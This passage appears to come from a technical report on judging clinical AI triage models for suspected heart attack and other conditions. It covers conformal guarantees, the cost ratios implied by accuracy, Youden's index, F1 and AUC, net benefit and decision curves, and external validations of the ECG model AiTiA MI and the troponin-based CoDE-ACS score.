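A recent evaluation shows how little a small sample can establish. MEDI-AI is an iPhone system that reads photographs of ECG tracings and vital signs. Kyung, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission*, tested it on 2,000 emergency visits to a hospital in South Korea. Eleven patients had a heart attack with ST elevation, a severe kind that needs immediate treatment. The system found ten of them and raised no false alarms.

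The system missed one of eleven severe heart attacks, a miss rate of 9.1% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41.3%. It found 24 of 26 cases of acute coronary syndrome (ACS) of any kind, and the upper limit on that miss rate is 25.1%. The AUC was 1.0 for both, so the misses happened only because the cutoffs were too high. A lower cutoff would have caught all eleven severe heart attacks in this sample, but that result would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 28%.

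Kyung and colleagues conclude that their data don't support using the system to rule out heart attacks. A separate part of the system, which sorts patients by urgency, identified only 92 of 370 critical patients.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, which medical records often are not. *PathoSafe* describes a test on microscope images in which a guarantee computed as if every cell were independent held in only 20% of re-splits of the data. Cells on the same slide resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand separate patients would. Repeat visits by one patient cause the same problem, and Kyung and colleagues couldn't tell how many of their 2,000 visits were repeats.

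### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. The developer again scores $n$ heart attack patients whom the model hasn't seen, but now allows $m$ misses if

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next heart attack patient as a miss. If that patient comes from the same population as the other $n$, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the next one, so the chance that the model misses the next one is at most $\alpha$. For a limit of 1%, 99 heart attacks are enough, instead of 299.

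The method also works for errors that vary in size, as long as a more cautious cutoff never makes the error larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

So the average was within the limit, but many individual splits must have been above it. With 1,000 heart attacks and a 1% limit, the rule allows nine misses, while Tong's procedure allows four. The rule's cutoff has a true miss rate above 1% in about 46% of such samples. A hospital uses only one cutoff, so it may well prefer the stricter guarantee.

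An average over patients can also hide a group in which the model does badly. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that analyzes video of gallbladder operations and confirms when the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to start clipping. A false confirmation could contribute to a serious bile duct injury, so they set a limit of 10% on false confirmations. Of 39 test videos that two experts had judged inadequate and a third had judged adequate, the software wrongly confirmed eight, or 21%. Such videos look almost adequate, so the software gives them high scores.

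When Xiang and colleagues applied the limit to the disputed videos as well, the software wrongly confirmed two of the 39, but the share of adequate operations it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

The neglected group can be the patients who have the condition. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a model that predicts death within two years from lung cancer to 123 patients from another cohort, 28 of whom had died. For each patient, the method lists the outcomes it can't exclude, and the list should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. Patients whose list contains only "survives" are not reviewed by a doctor. After the researchers adjusted the predictions for the lower death rate, the lists contained the true outcome for 91% of patients, but 39% of the patients who died had gone without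 review.

The guarantee still held because it limited errors across all patients, not among those who died. If 23% of patients die and the method may be wrong about 10% of all patients, it can be wrong about 44% of those who die. A separate guarantee for the patients who died cut the share of them released without review to 1.7%, but only because 96% of all patients were sent to a doctor. The method needed at least nine deaths to set a cutoff for that group, but the calibration samples contained seven on average.

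The guarantee may not hold at another hospital. In the blood test example, suppose a second hospital's ACS patients score half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because they arrive earlier. The cutoff that missed 1% of cases at the first hospital would miss 3.4% at the second. Corrections for such changes rely on assumptions that can be wrong. Li and colleagues tried a method that assumes cohorts differ only in their death rate. When applied to a model that used scans, it released 85% of the patients who died.

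### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, applied a related method to alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Of the 5,037 alarms in their dataset, which came from American intensive care units, 71% were false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or refers it to a clinician, with a guarantee at 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine.

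On 482 test alarms, the system silenced 74.8% of the false ones and 1.5% of the genuine ones, or about two of 137. With a limit of 10%, it silenced 87.4% of the false alarms and nearly 9% of the genuine ones. A limit of 2% was almost never achievable with the available data.

Trying many cutoffs makes this harder, because each one is another chance to pass by luck, so each must pass a stricter test. With 885 candidate rules, a version that chose the rule on one set of data and checked it on another met the 5% limit in 1 of 15 runs. It met the limit in 8 runs when Syed and Yasaei used separate data beforehand to decide how many candidates to try. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, had a similar problem with a rare skin cancer. Their system made no dangerous errors in 42 cases. If they had tried only one rule, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 6.9%, but correcting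 for all the rules they tried raised it to 21.6%.

### Building the limit into training

Developers can also apply a limit while the model learns, an approach called constrained training. In one common method, the computer alternates between adjusting the model to reduce a smooth version of the Lagrangian and updating $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the model misses more cases than the limit allows and lowers it if the model misses fewer. $\lambda$ therefore acts as a training weight that the computer adjusts until the model meets the limit.

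*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports that including the limit in training cut the false positive rate of models that outline tumours in images by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit. This is more encouraging than most of the results for cost-weighted training, although the errors are misclassified pixels, not patients wrongly sent home.

A model that meets the limit on missed cases for its training patients may still exceed it for new ones, so the developer has to set the final cutoff, with a safety margin, on patients kept out of training. The margin always adds some false alarms. According to *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, a classifier that approaches the best possible one as it gets more data can't also guarantee the limit on a finite sample.

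### Referral as a third choice

So far the model has had to choose between home and a work-up, but it can also pass a patient to a senior doctor. Suppose a missed ACS costs 49 units, an unneeded work-up costs 1, and a referral costs 0.5 in the doctor's time and the patient's waiting. If the doctor always decides correctly, the expected harms for a patient with risk $p$ are:

- Home: $49p$
- Work-up: $1-p$
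- Referral: $0.5$

Referral is the best choice for patients whose risk is between about 1% (0.5/49) and 50%. The model should send patients below that range home and order an immediate work-up for those above it. If the loss from a referral were 0.98 units or more, the model should refer nobody, and the single threshold of 2% would apply again.

Real doctors make mistakes, and this narrows the range a great deal. A referral works like the diagnostic tests discussed earlier, with its own sensitivity, specificity and cost, so Pauker and Kassirer's two formulas apply. The figures for the doctors here are invented:

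| Doctor who sees the referred patients | Share of ACS missed | Share of others worked up | Cost of referral | Refer patients with a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0% to 50% |
| Careful | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.5% to 9.2% |
| Careful, but accepts a low estimate unchecked one time in five | 24% | 16% | 0.5 | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Overloaded | 10% | 30% | 0.6 | Nobody |

The third doctor has automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer instead of checking it. Referral becomes nearly pointless when one case in five goes unchecked.

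There is little direct evidence on how doctors handle referrals from systems like these. Xiang and colleagues call automation bias the main human risk of software that confirms a surgeon's view, but they tested the software on recorded videos, with no surgeon using it. Syed and Yasaei note that intensive care monitors raise alarms faster than staff can attend to them, but their test also used stored data. Until someone measures how accurate doctors are on the referred patients, a guarantee for the patients the model handles alone is weak evidence that the whole department is safe.

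A doctor's usual accuracy is also a poor guide to their accuracy on referred patients, who are the harder cases. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a method with a separate guarantee for these patients. The method limits errors among the patients the model decides on, and for each of the others it gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses, calibrated only on similarly difficult cases. Treating the two groups separately also helps control errors in the model's own decisions. In a test on detecting a mutation in brain tumours, with an error limit of 5%, an ordinary conformal method was wrong in 9.6% of the cases it selected for action, and the new method in 4.6%.

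Referral can also make a weak model look safe. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) tested predictions of premature birth from the electrical activity of the womb. The method's answers included the true outcome about 90% of the time, as intended. But for 72.7% of the women the answer was "either", which gives the doctor no new information. A hospital should therefore ask what share of patients are referred whenever a developer quotes a guarantee.

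### Limits compared with costs

The main advantage of a limit is that people understand it. A hospital board can agree on "no more than 1% missed" without assigning a value to a missed stroke, and an auditor can count the misses. However, one year of counts may not show whether a department meets the limit. A department that sees 300 heart attacks a year and misses 2% of them on average will still record three misses or fewer, and so appear to meet a 1% limit, about one year in seven.

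The main disadvantage of a hard limit is that it gives no basis for deciding how strict it should be. In the blood test example with 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have ACS, tightening the limit from 0.5% to 0.1% finds four more cases and adds about 1,730 unneeded work-ups, or more than 430 for each extra case found. If one in five of those work-ups included a catheterisation, and 2% of catheterisations caused a major complication, about seven people would be seriously harmed to find those four cases.

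In real data too, the number of false alarms added for each extra case found rises as the cutoff falls. *Predictors of surgical site infection/fracture related infection after open tibial fracture* reports how a model that predicts infection after a broken shin would perform at several cutoffs, among 913 patients of whom 125 had an infection. Lowering the cutoff from 25% to 20% adds about three false alarms for each extra infection found, and lowering it from 10% to 5% adds about seven. At 5%, the model still misses a quarter of the infections. Flagging every patient would find the rest, but would add about 11 false alarms for each extra infection found.

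A limit can also be too lax. Once a model misses only 0.9% of heart attacks, a hospital with a 1% limit has no reason to lower the cutoff further, even if doing so would find one more heart attack and add only two false alarms.

In Li and Yu's study of chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, a limit on dangerous errors conflicted with the costs that experts had assigned to errors. When the system added a penalty for taking no action on a patient with a serious finding, such errors fell from 4.68% to 0.54% of serious cases, but the average loss per patient under the experts' cost table rose from 0.39 to 1.18. By that table, which already counts the dangerous errors, the system did three times as much harm with the penalty. Either the table undervalued those errors or the penalty was too strong. The researchers could see the conflict only because they had specified both a limit and the costs.

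Before adopting a limit, a hospital can likewise calculate the cost ratio that limit implies for its own patients. With the invented blood test, a 1% limit implies a ratio of 130 if 10% of patients have ACS, and many emergency doctors would accept that ratio. A 0.1% limit implies a ratio of 4,900 if 2% have ACS. A hospital that wouldn't order 4,900 unneeded work-ups to find one case should choose a looser limit.

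## Measuring a trained model by the consequences of its decisions

Developers also assume a cost ratio when they choose a measure for comparing finished models, even if its formula contains no costs. A hospital that knows its own ratio can check whether the measure is consistent with that ratio. The hospital can also use net benefit, which takes the ratio as an input.

### The cost ratios inside common measures

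In *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain*, Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) applied the HEART score to chest pain patients at a hospital in Istanbul. Of 2,133 patients who arrived in the evening, at night, or on a weekend or holiday, 305 had a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days. The table shows what happens if doctors flag patients with at least 4, 6 or 7 points, the study's three cutoffs. The last two columns give the total harm, counting one unneeded work-up as 1.

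| Patients flagged | Events missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Youden's index | F1 | Harm at a cost ratio of 9 | Harm at a cost ratio of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 1,828 | 14% | 0 | 0.25 | 1,828 | 1,828 |
| 4 points or more | 13 | 1,267 | 40% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1,384 | 1,904 |
| 6 points or more | 75 | 411 | 77% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1,086 | 4,086 |
| 7 points or more | 136 | 167 | 86% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1,391 | 6,831 |
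| Nobody | 305 | 0 | 86% | 0 | 0 | 2,745 | 14,945 |

Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, weights a missed event and a false alarm equally, which implies a cost ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%. Accuracy is highest at the cutoff of 7, which misses 136 of the 305 events, and is almost as high when everybody is sent home.

Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Finding one more event raises sensitivity by 1/305, and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/1,828, so the index treats a missed event as about 6 times as bad as a false alarm (1,828/305). In general, this ratio is the number of patients without the condition divided by the number with it, which makes the threshold equal to the prevalence, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. Balancing the training data implies the same ratio, which depends only on how rare the condition is.

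The F1 score combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{(TP+FP)+(TP+FN)}$$

The denominator of F1 is the number of patients flagged plus the number who have the condition. Flagging one more patient with a risk of $p$ adds an average of $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach. For the HEART score, that threshold is about 26%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 2.8. A model with a highest F1 of 0.8 would have a threshold of 40% and a ratio of 1.5, so F1 gives missed cases less weight as the model improves.

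Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of their tests. Correct probabilities don't give the best expected F1 score, and F1 is neither purely statistical nor able to handle the costs of errors properly. It remains popular. A 2026 guideline for orthopaedic research, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, calls F1 particularly important for imbalanced datasets, though it also asks researchers to justify their measures by the clinical implications of different errors.

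The AUC does not correspond to a single cost ratio. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) prove that the AUC of a calibrated model can be read as its accuracy averaged over many prevalences, weighted according to the model's own predictions. Because a change in prevalence shifts the best cutoff just as a change in the cost ratio does, comparing two models by AUC can mean judging them under different mixes of costs that nobody chose.

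Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC as a measure of ranking, its only intended purpose, and recommend reporting it, but they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They are more critical of the area under the precision-recall curve, which many developers prefer when a condition is rare. That area leaves out true negatives, which for chest pain are the patients correctly spared a work-up.

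### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how choosing a cutoff by Youden's index would affect patients. They simulated a system that rules out low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist has to read them. They used 114,229 screening mammograms from one American centre, and 864 of the women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. They compared the cutoff that maximises Youden's index with a stricter one, chosen to avoid any overall increase in missed cancers.

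| | Youden cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms ruled out | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists had found | 141 | 30 |
| Women without cancer spared a recall for more tests | 5,803 | 2,444 |

Radiologists might read the remaining mammograms better, because there would be fewer of them and a larger share would show cancer. Nobody has measured this improvement, but Bernstein and colleagues assumed for illustration that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in this group. Under that assumption, the net number of additional missed cancers is 121 at the Youden cutoff. The paper reports zero at the stricter cutoff, although its counts imply about nine fewer missed cancers than now (30 lost and 39 gained). If radiologists found only 10% of the previously missed cancers, the stricter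 cutoff would add about 17 missed cancers.

There were 131 women without cancer for every woman with it, so Youden's index gives one missed cancer the same weight as 131 unneeded readings. If a reading takes three minutes, that is less than seven hours of a radiologist's time. Compared with the stricter cutoff, the looser one also spares about 30 women without cancer a recall for each additional radiologist-detected cancer it misses.

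Bernstein and colleagues avoid assigning values to errors because such values are hard to define and defend, but their stricter cutoff still implies a ratio between them. The next looser cutoff would rule out about 6,000 more mammograms, 18 of them from women with cancer. Choosing the stricter cutoff therefore means reading about 330 more mammograms for each additional cancer it avoids ruling out.

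### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit makes the cost ratio explicit. At a decision threshold $t$, it is

$$NB(t)=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ is one divided by the cost ratio, so at a threshold of 2% each false positive cancels 1/49 of a true positive. For Models A and B, the two invented models compared earlier, this gives

$$NB_A=0.100-\frac{0.900}{49}=0.082 \qquad NB_B=0.099-\frac{0.401}{49}=0.091$$

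The model with the worse log loss and AUC has the higher net benefit.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. Model B's advantage of 0.0092 is equivalent to finding nine more heart attacks per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. Multiplying the advantage by the cost ratio converts it into unneeded work-ups avoided. The result, 0.0092 × 49, is about 0.45 per patient, or 450 fewer work-ups per 1,000 patients with no more heart attacks missed. This is the same as the 450-unit difference in harm between the two models. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend using unneeded work-ups avoided as the unit when the usual practice is to treat everybody.

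*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced the decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold. The plot also has a line for treating everybody and a line for treating nobody, and the net benefit of treating nobody is always zero. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that failed this test. It did worse than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood marker, because it underestimated the risk.

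The threshold for treatment has to come from the harms of the two errors, and the curve then shows whether the model helps at that threshold. Readers sometimes make the mistake of choosing the threshold from the curve. If a model does best between 30% and 40%, they conclude that doctors should treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30% or 40%.

### A unit error in the HEART study

Eke Kurt and colleagues drew a decision curve for thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 10%, they report a net benefit of 0.071 for the HEART score and 0.048 for treating everybody. They describe the difference of 0.023 as about 23 unnecessary hospitalisations avoided per 1,000 patients.

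But the 23 are true positives. At a threshold of 10%, each is worth nine false positives, so the score avoids about 207 unneeded hospitalisations per 1,000 patients, nine times as many as the paper reports. The counts in the table confirm this. With a cutoff of 4 points, the score sends home 561 patients without an event and 13 with one. Each missed event cancels nine of the spared hospitalisations, which leaves 561 − 117 = 444 of 2,133 patients, or 208 per 1,000, with the small difference due to rounding.

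Even the corrected figure is right only if the hospital would otherwise have admitted everyone. It actually admitted 25% of these patients. Of all the patients, 73% had at least 4 points, so admitting everyone who did would have nearly tripled admissions.

The decision curve also understates how useful the score could be. The researchers took their risk estimates from an earlier Dutch study, which gave everyone with 4 to 6 points a risk of 12%. In Istanbul, the risk was 6.8% for patients with 4 or 5 points and 20% for those with 6. At a threshold of 10%, flagging only patients with 6 points or more would therefore raise the net benefit from 0.071 to 0.086.

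At a threshold of 2%, below the range of the curve, the score doesn't help. Patients with 3 points or fewer had a risk of 2.3%, so sending them home does slightly more harm than working everyone up (1,904 units against 1,828).

### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which shows harm instead of benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues compare the two in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). A cost curve has the same thresholds on its horizontal axis, but the costs of a missed case and a false alarm always add up to 2. At a threshold of 2%, the cost of a missed case is 1.96 and that of a false alarm is 0.04.

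One version, the Brier curve, applies each threshold to the model's probabilities as they are. The area under it is the Brier score. Another version uses the best possible cutoff at each cost ratio, as if someone had recalibrated the model perfectly. The gap between the two curves is the harm due to poor calibration. Millard and colleagues suggest adding the equivalent line to decision curves, which would have exposed the problem with the Dutch risk estimates.

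If $BC(t)$ is the height of the Brier curve and $\pi$ the prevalence, then

$$NB(t)=\pi-\frac{BC(t)}{2(1-t)}$$

The same model is therefore best on both curves at any given threshold. At a 2% threshold, Model B's Brier loss of 0.018 is half of Model A's 0.036, just as its 450 units of harm are half of Model A's 900.

Net benefit and the Brier curve can rank models differently when a hospital adds up results across thresholds, because net benefit treats a missed case as equally harmful at every threshold and the Brier curve doesn't. The hospital therefore has to know why its patients' thresholds differ before it combines them. Suppose half of its patients have a threshold of 2% and half have one of 10%, and Model B is better for the first half and Model A for the second. If the second half have a higher threshold because they are frail and would gain less from treatment, an unneeded work-up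 does the same harm in both halves. With 1,000 patients in each half, Model B then does less harm overall, 860 units against Model A's 1,200. If the second half instead have kidney disease that makes the work-up riskier, a missed case does the same harm in both halves, and Model A does less harm overall, about 2,530 units against Model B's 2,680.

### When the prevalence is uncertain

A developer often doesn't know how common the condition will be where hospitals use the model. Flores and colleagues propose a log score that averages net benefit over a range of prevalences. The user sets the cost ratio and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and the score weights the range evenly on a log-odds scale. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on prevalences below 1 in 1,000.

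The method first adjusts the model's predictions to each prevalence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 5% risk of ACS at a hospital where 10% of patients have it. The same findings would mean a risk of about 1% at a hospital where 2% have ACS, and about 11% where 20% do. If the threshold for a work-up is a 2% risk, the patient should go home from the hospital with the lowest prevalence and have the work-up at the other two.

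Averaging over all the prevalences gives a modified log loss. Unlike ordinary log loss, it doesn't reward the model for making a prediction more extreme once the decision is the same across the whole range of prevalences.

Flores and colleagues tried the approach on predictions of death in intensive care. The model had a higher AUC for Black patients than for white patients, but its calibration was poor for Black patients and almost perfect for white patients. Their method measures ranking (AUC) and calibration in the same units, so a hospital can see which matters more. The sample was too small to draw conclusions about the model itself.

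The score assumes that patients with ACS look the same everywhere and that only their share of all patients varies. This assumption fails if patients at one hospital arrive earlier in their illness. The score also needs a fixed cost ratio. Flores and colleagues have a version for uncertain ratios, but they describe its formulas as opaque and slow to compute.

### Objections to net benefit

Critics often complain that net benefit depends on a threshold nobody agrees on. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5, for a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on an ovarian tumour.

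Vickers and colleagues reply that a decision curve needs only a range of cost ratios. If one model is best across the whole range, the hospital can choose it without settling the disagreement. Model B, for example, does less harm than Model A at every cost ratio from about 15 to 499. If the curves cross within the range, the evidence supports each model only for some preferences, and the hospital has to narrow the range or do a fuller analysis.

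Net benefit also assumes that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. If it has a fixed number of beds, it can fill them with the patients at highest risk, whatever the threshold. If two models flag the same number of patients, the one that finds more cases then has the higher net benefit, whatever the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. This doesn't apply when the number of free beds changes by the hour, because the hospital then has to include the delay to other patients in the threshold.

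The basic formula leaves out the harm and effort of obtaining the prediction. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction in which doctors say how many patients they would test to find one case if the test were perfect, and the analyst subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. Suppose Model B needs an extra blood test and doctors would accept 1,000 of these per case found. Its advantage over Model A falls from 0.0092 to 0.0082. If it needs a CT scan instead and doctors would accept only 100 scans per case, the correction is 0.01, which is larger than the original advantage.

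Chance is harder to deal with. Vickers and colleagues argue that the best choice is the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, just as someone in a hurry should take the bus route that has been faster on average, even if there are few data. This makes sense for a choice that has to be made today, but a hospital can usually collect more data first. In the Istanbul study, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is equivalent to a range of 8 to 22 missed events. At a cost ratio of 49, the HEART score would do less harm than working up every patient if it missed 8 events and more harm if it missed 22, so the data aren't enough to decide whether to use it.

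### What reviews of AI triage report

Most studies of AI triage don't report enough to calculate net benefit. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. They could combine the results of only four, published between 2018 and 2021, whose models predicted critical illness in adult emergency patients. The combined AUC was 0.874, and the AUC at a new hospital could plausibly fall between 0.80 and 0.92. In each of the four studies, the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with an AUC 0.065 to 0.12 higher.

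They also projected what AI triage might do in 10,000 emergency visits, using studies that reported results at a particular cutoff. Depending on the assumptions, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even the least favourable combination, ten extra false alarms for each extra case found, is a trade most emergency doctors would accept. At a cost ratio of 49, net benefit would rise by 0.001 to 0.004.

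These figures, including the 12 to 38 fewer missed illnesses, were calculated from reported error rates rather than observed. Where a study gave no prevalence, the calculation used an assumed one. Ashour and colleagues rated only one of the 14 prediction studies in the review as having a low risk of bias. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2026), a separate review of 14 studies, found no prospective or randomised trials and no evidence of direct benefit to patients.

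Error rates are also hard to compare when studies define errors differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest rate may be due to that study's stricter definition, which was based on harm.

### Risk management and regulation

Medical device manufacturers already have to consider how bad an error would be. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer lists the ways its device could lead to harm, estimates both quantities for each, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings to users.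 It must also keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

The probability of harm has two parts: the chance that the device creates a dangerous situation and the chance that this situation injures someone. In 10,000 patients, Model B would send home 10 with a heart attack. If one in ten of these patients died as a result, the risk would be one death per 10,000 patients. The model would also cause about 4,000 unnecessary work-ups and, at the catheterisation and complication rates assumed earlier, about 16 major complications.

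Many manufacturers put such estimates into a grid, with categories such as "rare" and "catastrophic", and judge each risk separately. This works badly for choosing a decision threshold, because lowering the threshold reduces the risk of missed cases but increases the risk of false alarms. A grid can show that both risks are acceptable at several thresholds without showing which threshold does the least harm. Net benefit can show that, but calculating it requires a ratio between the harms of the two errors, which the standard doesn't prescribe.

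Regulators also consider the consequences of errors. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance on benefits and risks, reviewers of high-risk and novel devices should consider how severe, likely and lasting a device's possible harms are. For diagnostic devices, they should also consider what happens to patients after a false positive or a false negative. Most AI devices reach the American market by another route, in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, often using figures such as sensitivity and specificity.

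For software that rules out mammograms, Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the cutoff so that the total number of missed cancers doesn't rise. The company would first have to run the software on local data and test how many more cancers radiologists find when they read only the remaining mammograms.

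## What AI for suspected heart attack has done in hospitals

Researchers have tested most AI systems for suspected heart attack only on stored records, where a missed case harms nobody. The few systems doctors have used on patients changed some treatments and helped open some arteries sooner. However, a randomised trial in twelve Australian hospitals found no fall in deaths, heart attacks or readmissions.

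### An ECG model that ruled out one patient in seven

AiTiA MI is a South Korean deep learning model that estimates the probability of a heart attack from the ECG alone. Its developers chose two cutoffs using data from Korean patients. Below 2%, the model rules a heart attack out, and at 41.8% or above it rules one in. The developers set the lower cutoff to catch 99% of heart attacks.

Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, ran the model on European emergency patients. One of their two groups came from the long-running APACE study and included 5,031 patients who also had a troponin test on arrival. About 19% were having a heart attack. The model ruled out a heart attack in 706 patients (14%), with a sensitivity of 97.6%, but 23 of those 706 (3.3%) were having one.

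In Europe, the model's predictions were too extreme, so they were too low for the patients it rated as lowest risk. If it had been calibrated, fewer than 2% of the patients below its 2% cutoff would have had a heart attack. It also ranked patients less accurately in Europe, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.91 in Korea.

A 2% cutoff implies that a missed heart attack is 49 times as bad as an unneeded work-up. At that ratio, sending the 706 patients home would spare 683 people an unneeded work-up, but the 23 missed heart attacks would do as much harm as 1,127 unneeded work-ups (23 × 49). The hospital would do better to work up everyone, unless it considers a missed heart attack less than 30 times as bad. In the second group, from Basel, the model missed 34 heart attacks among 1,437 ruled-out patients, so the break-even ratio is 41.

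Most of the missed patients were not among those in the greatest danger. All 23 in APACE had a heart attack without ST elevation, and only one had a blocked or nearly blocked artery of the kind that needs urgent opening. Thirteen had a type 2 heart attack, in which the heart muscle runs short of oxygen because of a problem such as a very fast heartbeat or anaemia, rather than a clot on a damaged artery wall (type 1). If missing a type 2 heart attack did no harm, the rule would save about 200 units at a cost ratio of 49 instead of losing 444. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since these patients also need treatment for the cause of the oxygen shortage.

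Type 2 heart attacks made up 5% of all heart attacks in the Korean data and about 20% in the European data, which explains part of the fall in sensitivity. Women were 36% of the European patients but 32 of the 57 people (56%) the model missed across both groups, though its AUC was about the same for both sexes. With so few misses, women's larger share could still be due to chance.

Champetier and colleagues then simulated a second step, in which patients the ECG model had left undecided went home if their first troponin was below 5 ng/L. This step raised the number ruled out from 706 to 1,641 and missed about one more heart attack, lowering sensitivity from 97.6% to 97.5%. Nearly all the misses came from letting patients skip the blood test because of their ECG. Troponin alone had an AUC of 0.94, and adding the ECG model raised it to 0.95. No lower cutoff for the ECG model brought both its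 sensitivity and its negative predictive value above 99%.

### CoDE-ACS: more patients ruled out after one blood test

Guidelines use the same troponin cutoffs for everyone, although troponin also depends on age, kidney function and the time since the pain began. The CoDE-ACS model combines the troponin level with twelve other facts, including these, and scores the probability of a heart attack from 0 to 100. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10,038 Scottish patients in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (2023). Two clinicians reviewed each patient's records to decide the label, counting type 1 heart attacks and those caused by a blocked stent, but not type 2. The researchers left out patients with ST elevation, who go straight to catheterisation.

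They chose each cutoff to meet a target. For the lower cutoff, the target was a negative predictive value of 99.5% among patients whose first troponin was normal, based partly on a survey of the risk doctors accept. The highest score that met this target was just under 3. The table shows how this cutoff performed in 10,286 other patients, 1,299 of whom had a heart attack. The sensitivity can be used to estimate how many of those heart attacks it missed.

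| Rule after the first blood test | Patients ruled out | Negative predictive value | Sensitivity | Heart attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed troponin cutoff | 27% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 22 |
| CoDE-ACS score below 2 | 50% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 16 |
| CoDE-ACS score below 3 | 61% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 27 |

The figures in the first row are inconsistent. A negative predictive value of 99.7% would mean about 8 missed heart attacks, not 22. Even if 8 is correct, switching from the fixed cutoff to a score below 3 rules out about 180 more patients without a heart attack for each additional heart attack missed, so a hospital with a cost ratio of 49 or 99 should switch.

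The choice between the two CoDE-ACS cutoffs is closer. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 rules out about 1,100 more patients and misses about 11 more heart attacks, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The median American clinician in the survey described earlier would accept a 0.25% risk, which implies a ratio of 399 to 1 and so a cutoff of 2 or lower. Doudesis and colleagues expect hospitals to choose their own cutoffs, and their software allows this.

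The upper cutoff is 61, chosen so that, among patients with a raised first troponin, about 80% of those above it would have a heart attack. If this cutoff decided who got any work-up at all, it would imply that a false alarm is worse than a missed heart attack. It makes sense only because patients with scores from 3 to 60 stay for a second blood test. In the validation data, 75.5% of patients above the cutoff had a heart attack (67.5% of women and 78.5% of men), compared with 63.6% of those flagged by the usual troponin limits.

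CoDE-ACS is far more useful than the ECG model, even though its sensitivity for type 1 heart attacks without ST elevation is slightly lower. The ECG model reached a sensitivity of 98.4% in APACE by ruling out only about one patient in seven, and 1.4% of those it ruled out had such a heart attack. CoDE-ACS ruled out three in five, with a miss rate of 0.4%. The two models were tested on fairly similar patients, since more than half of the CoDE-ACS validation patients also came from APACE. The comparison favours CoDE-ACS in one respect, because it uses troponin as an input and a raised troponin is part of the definition of a heart attack.

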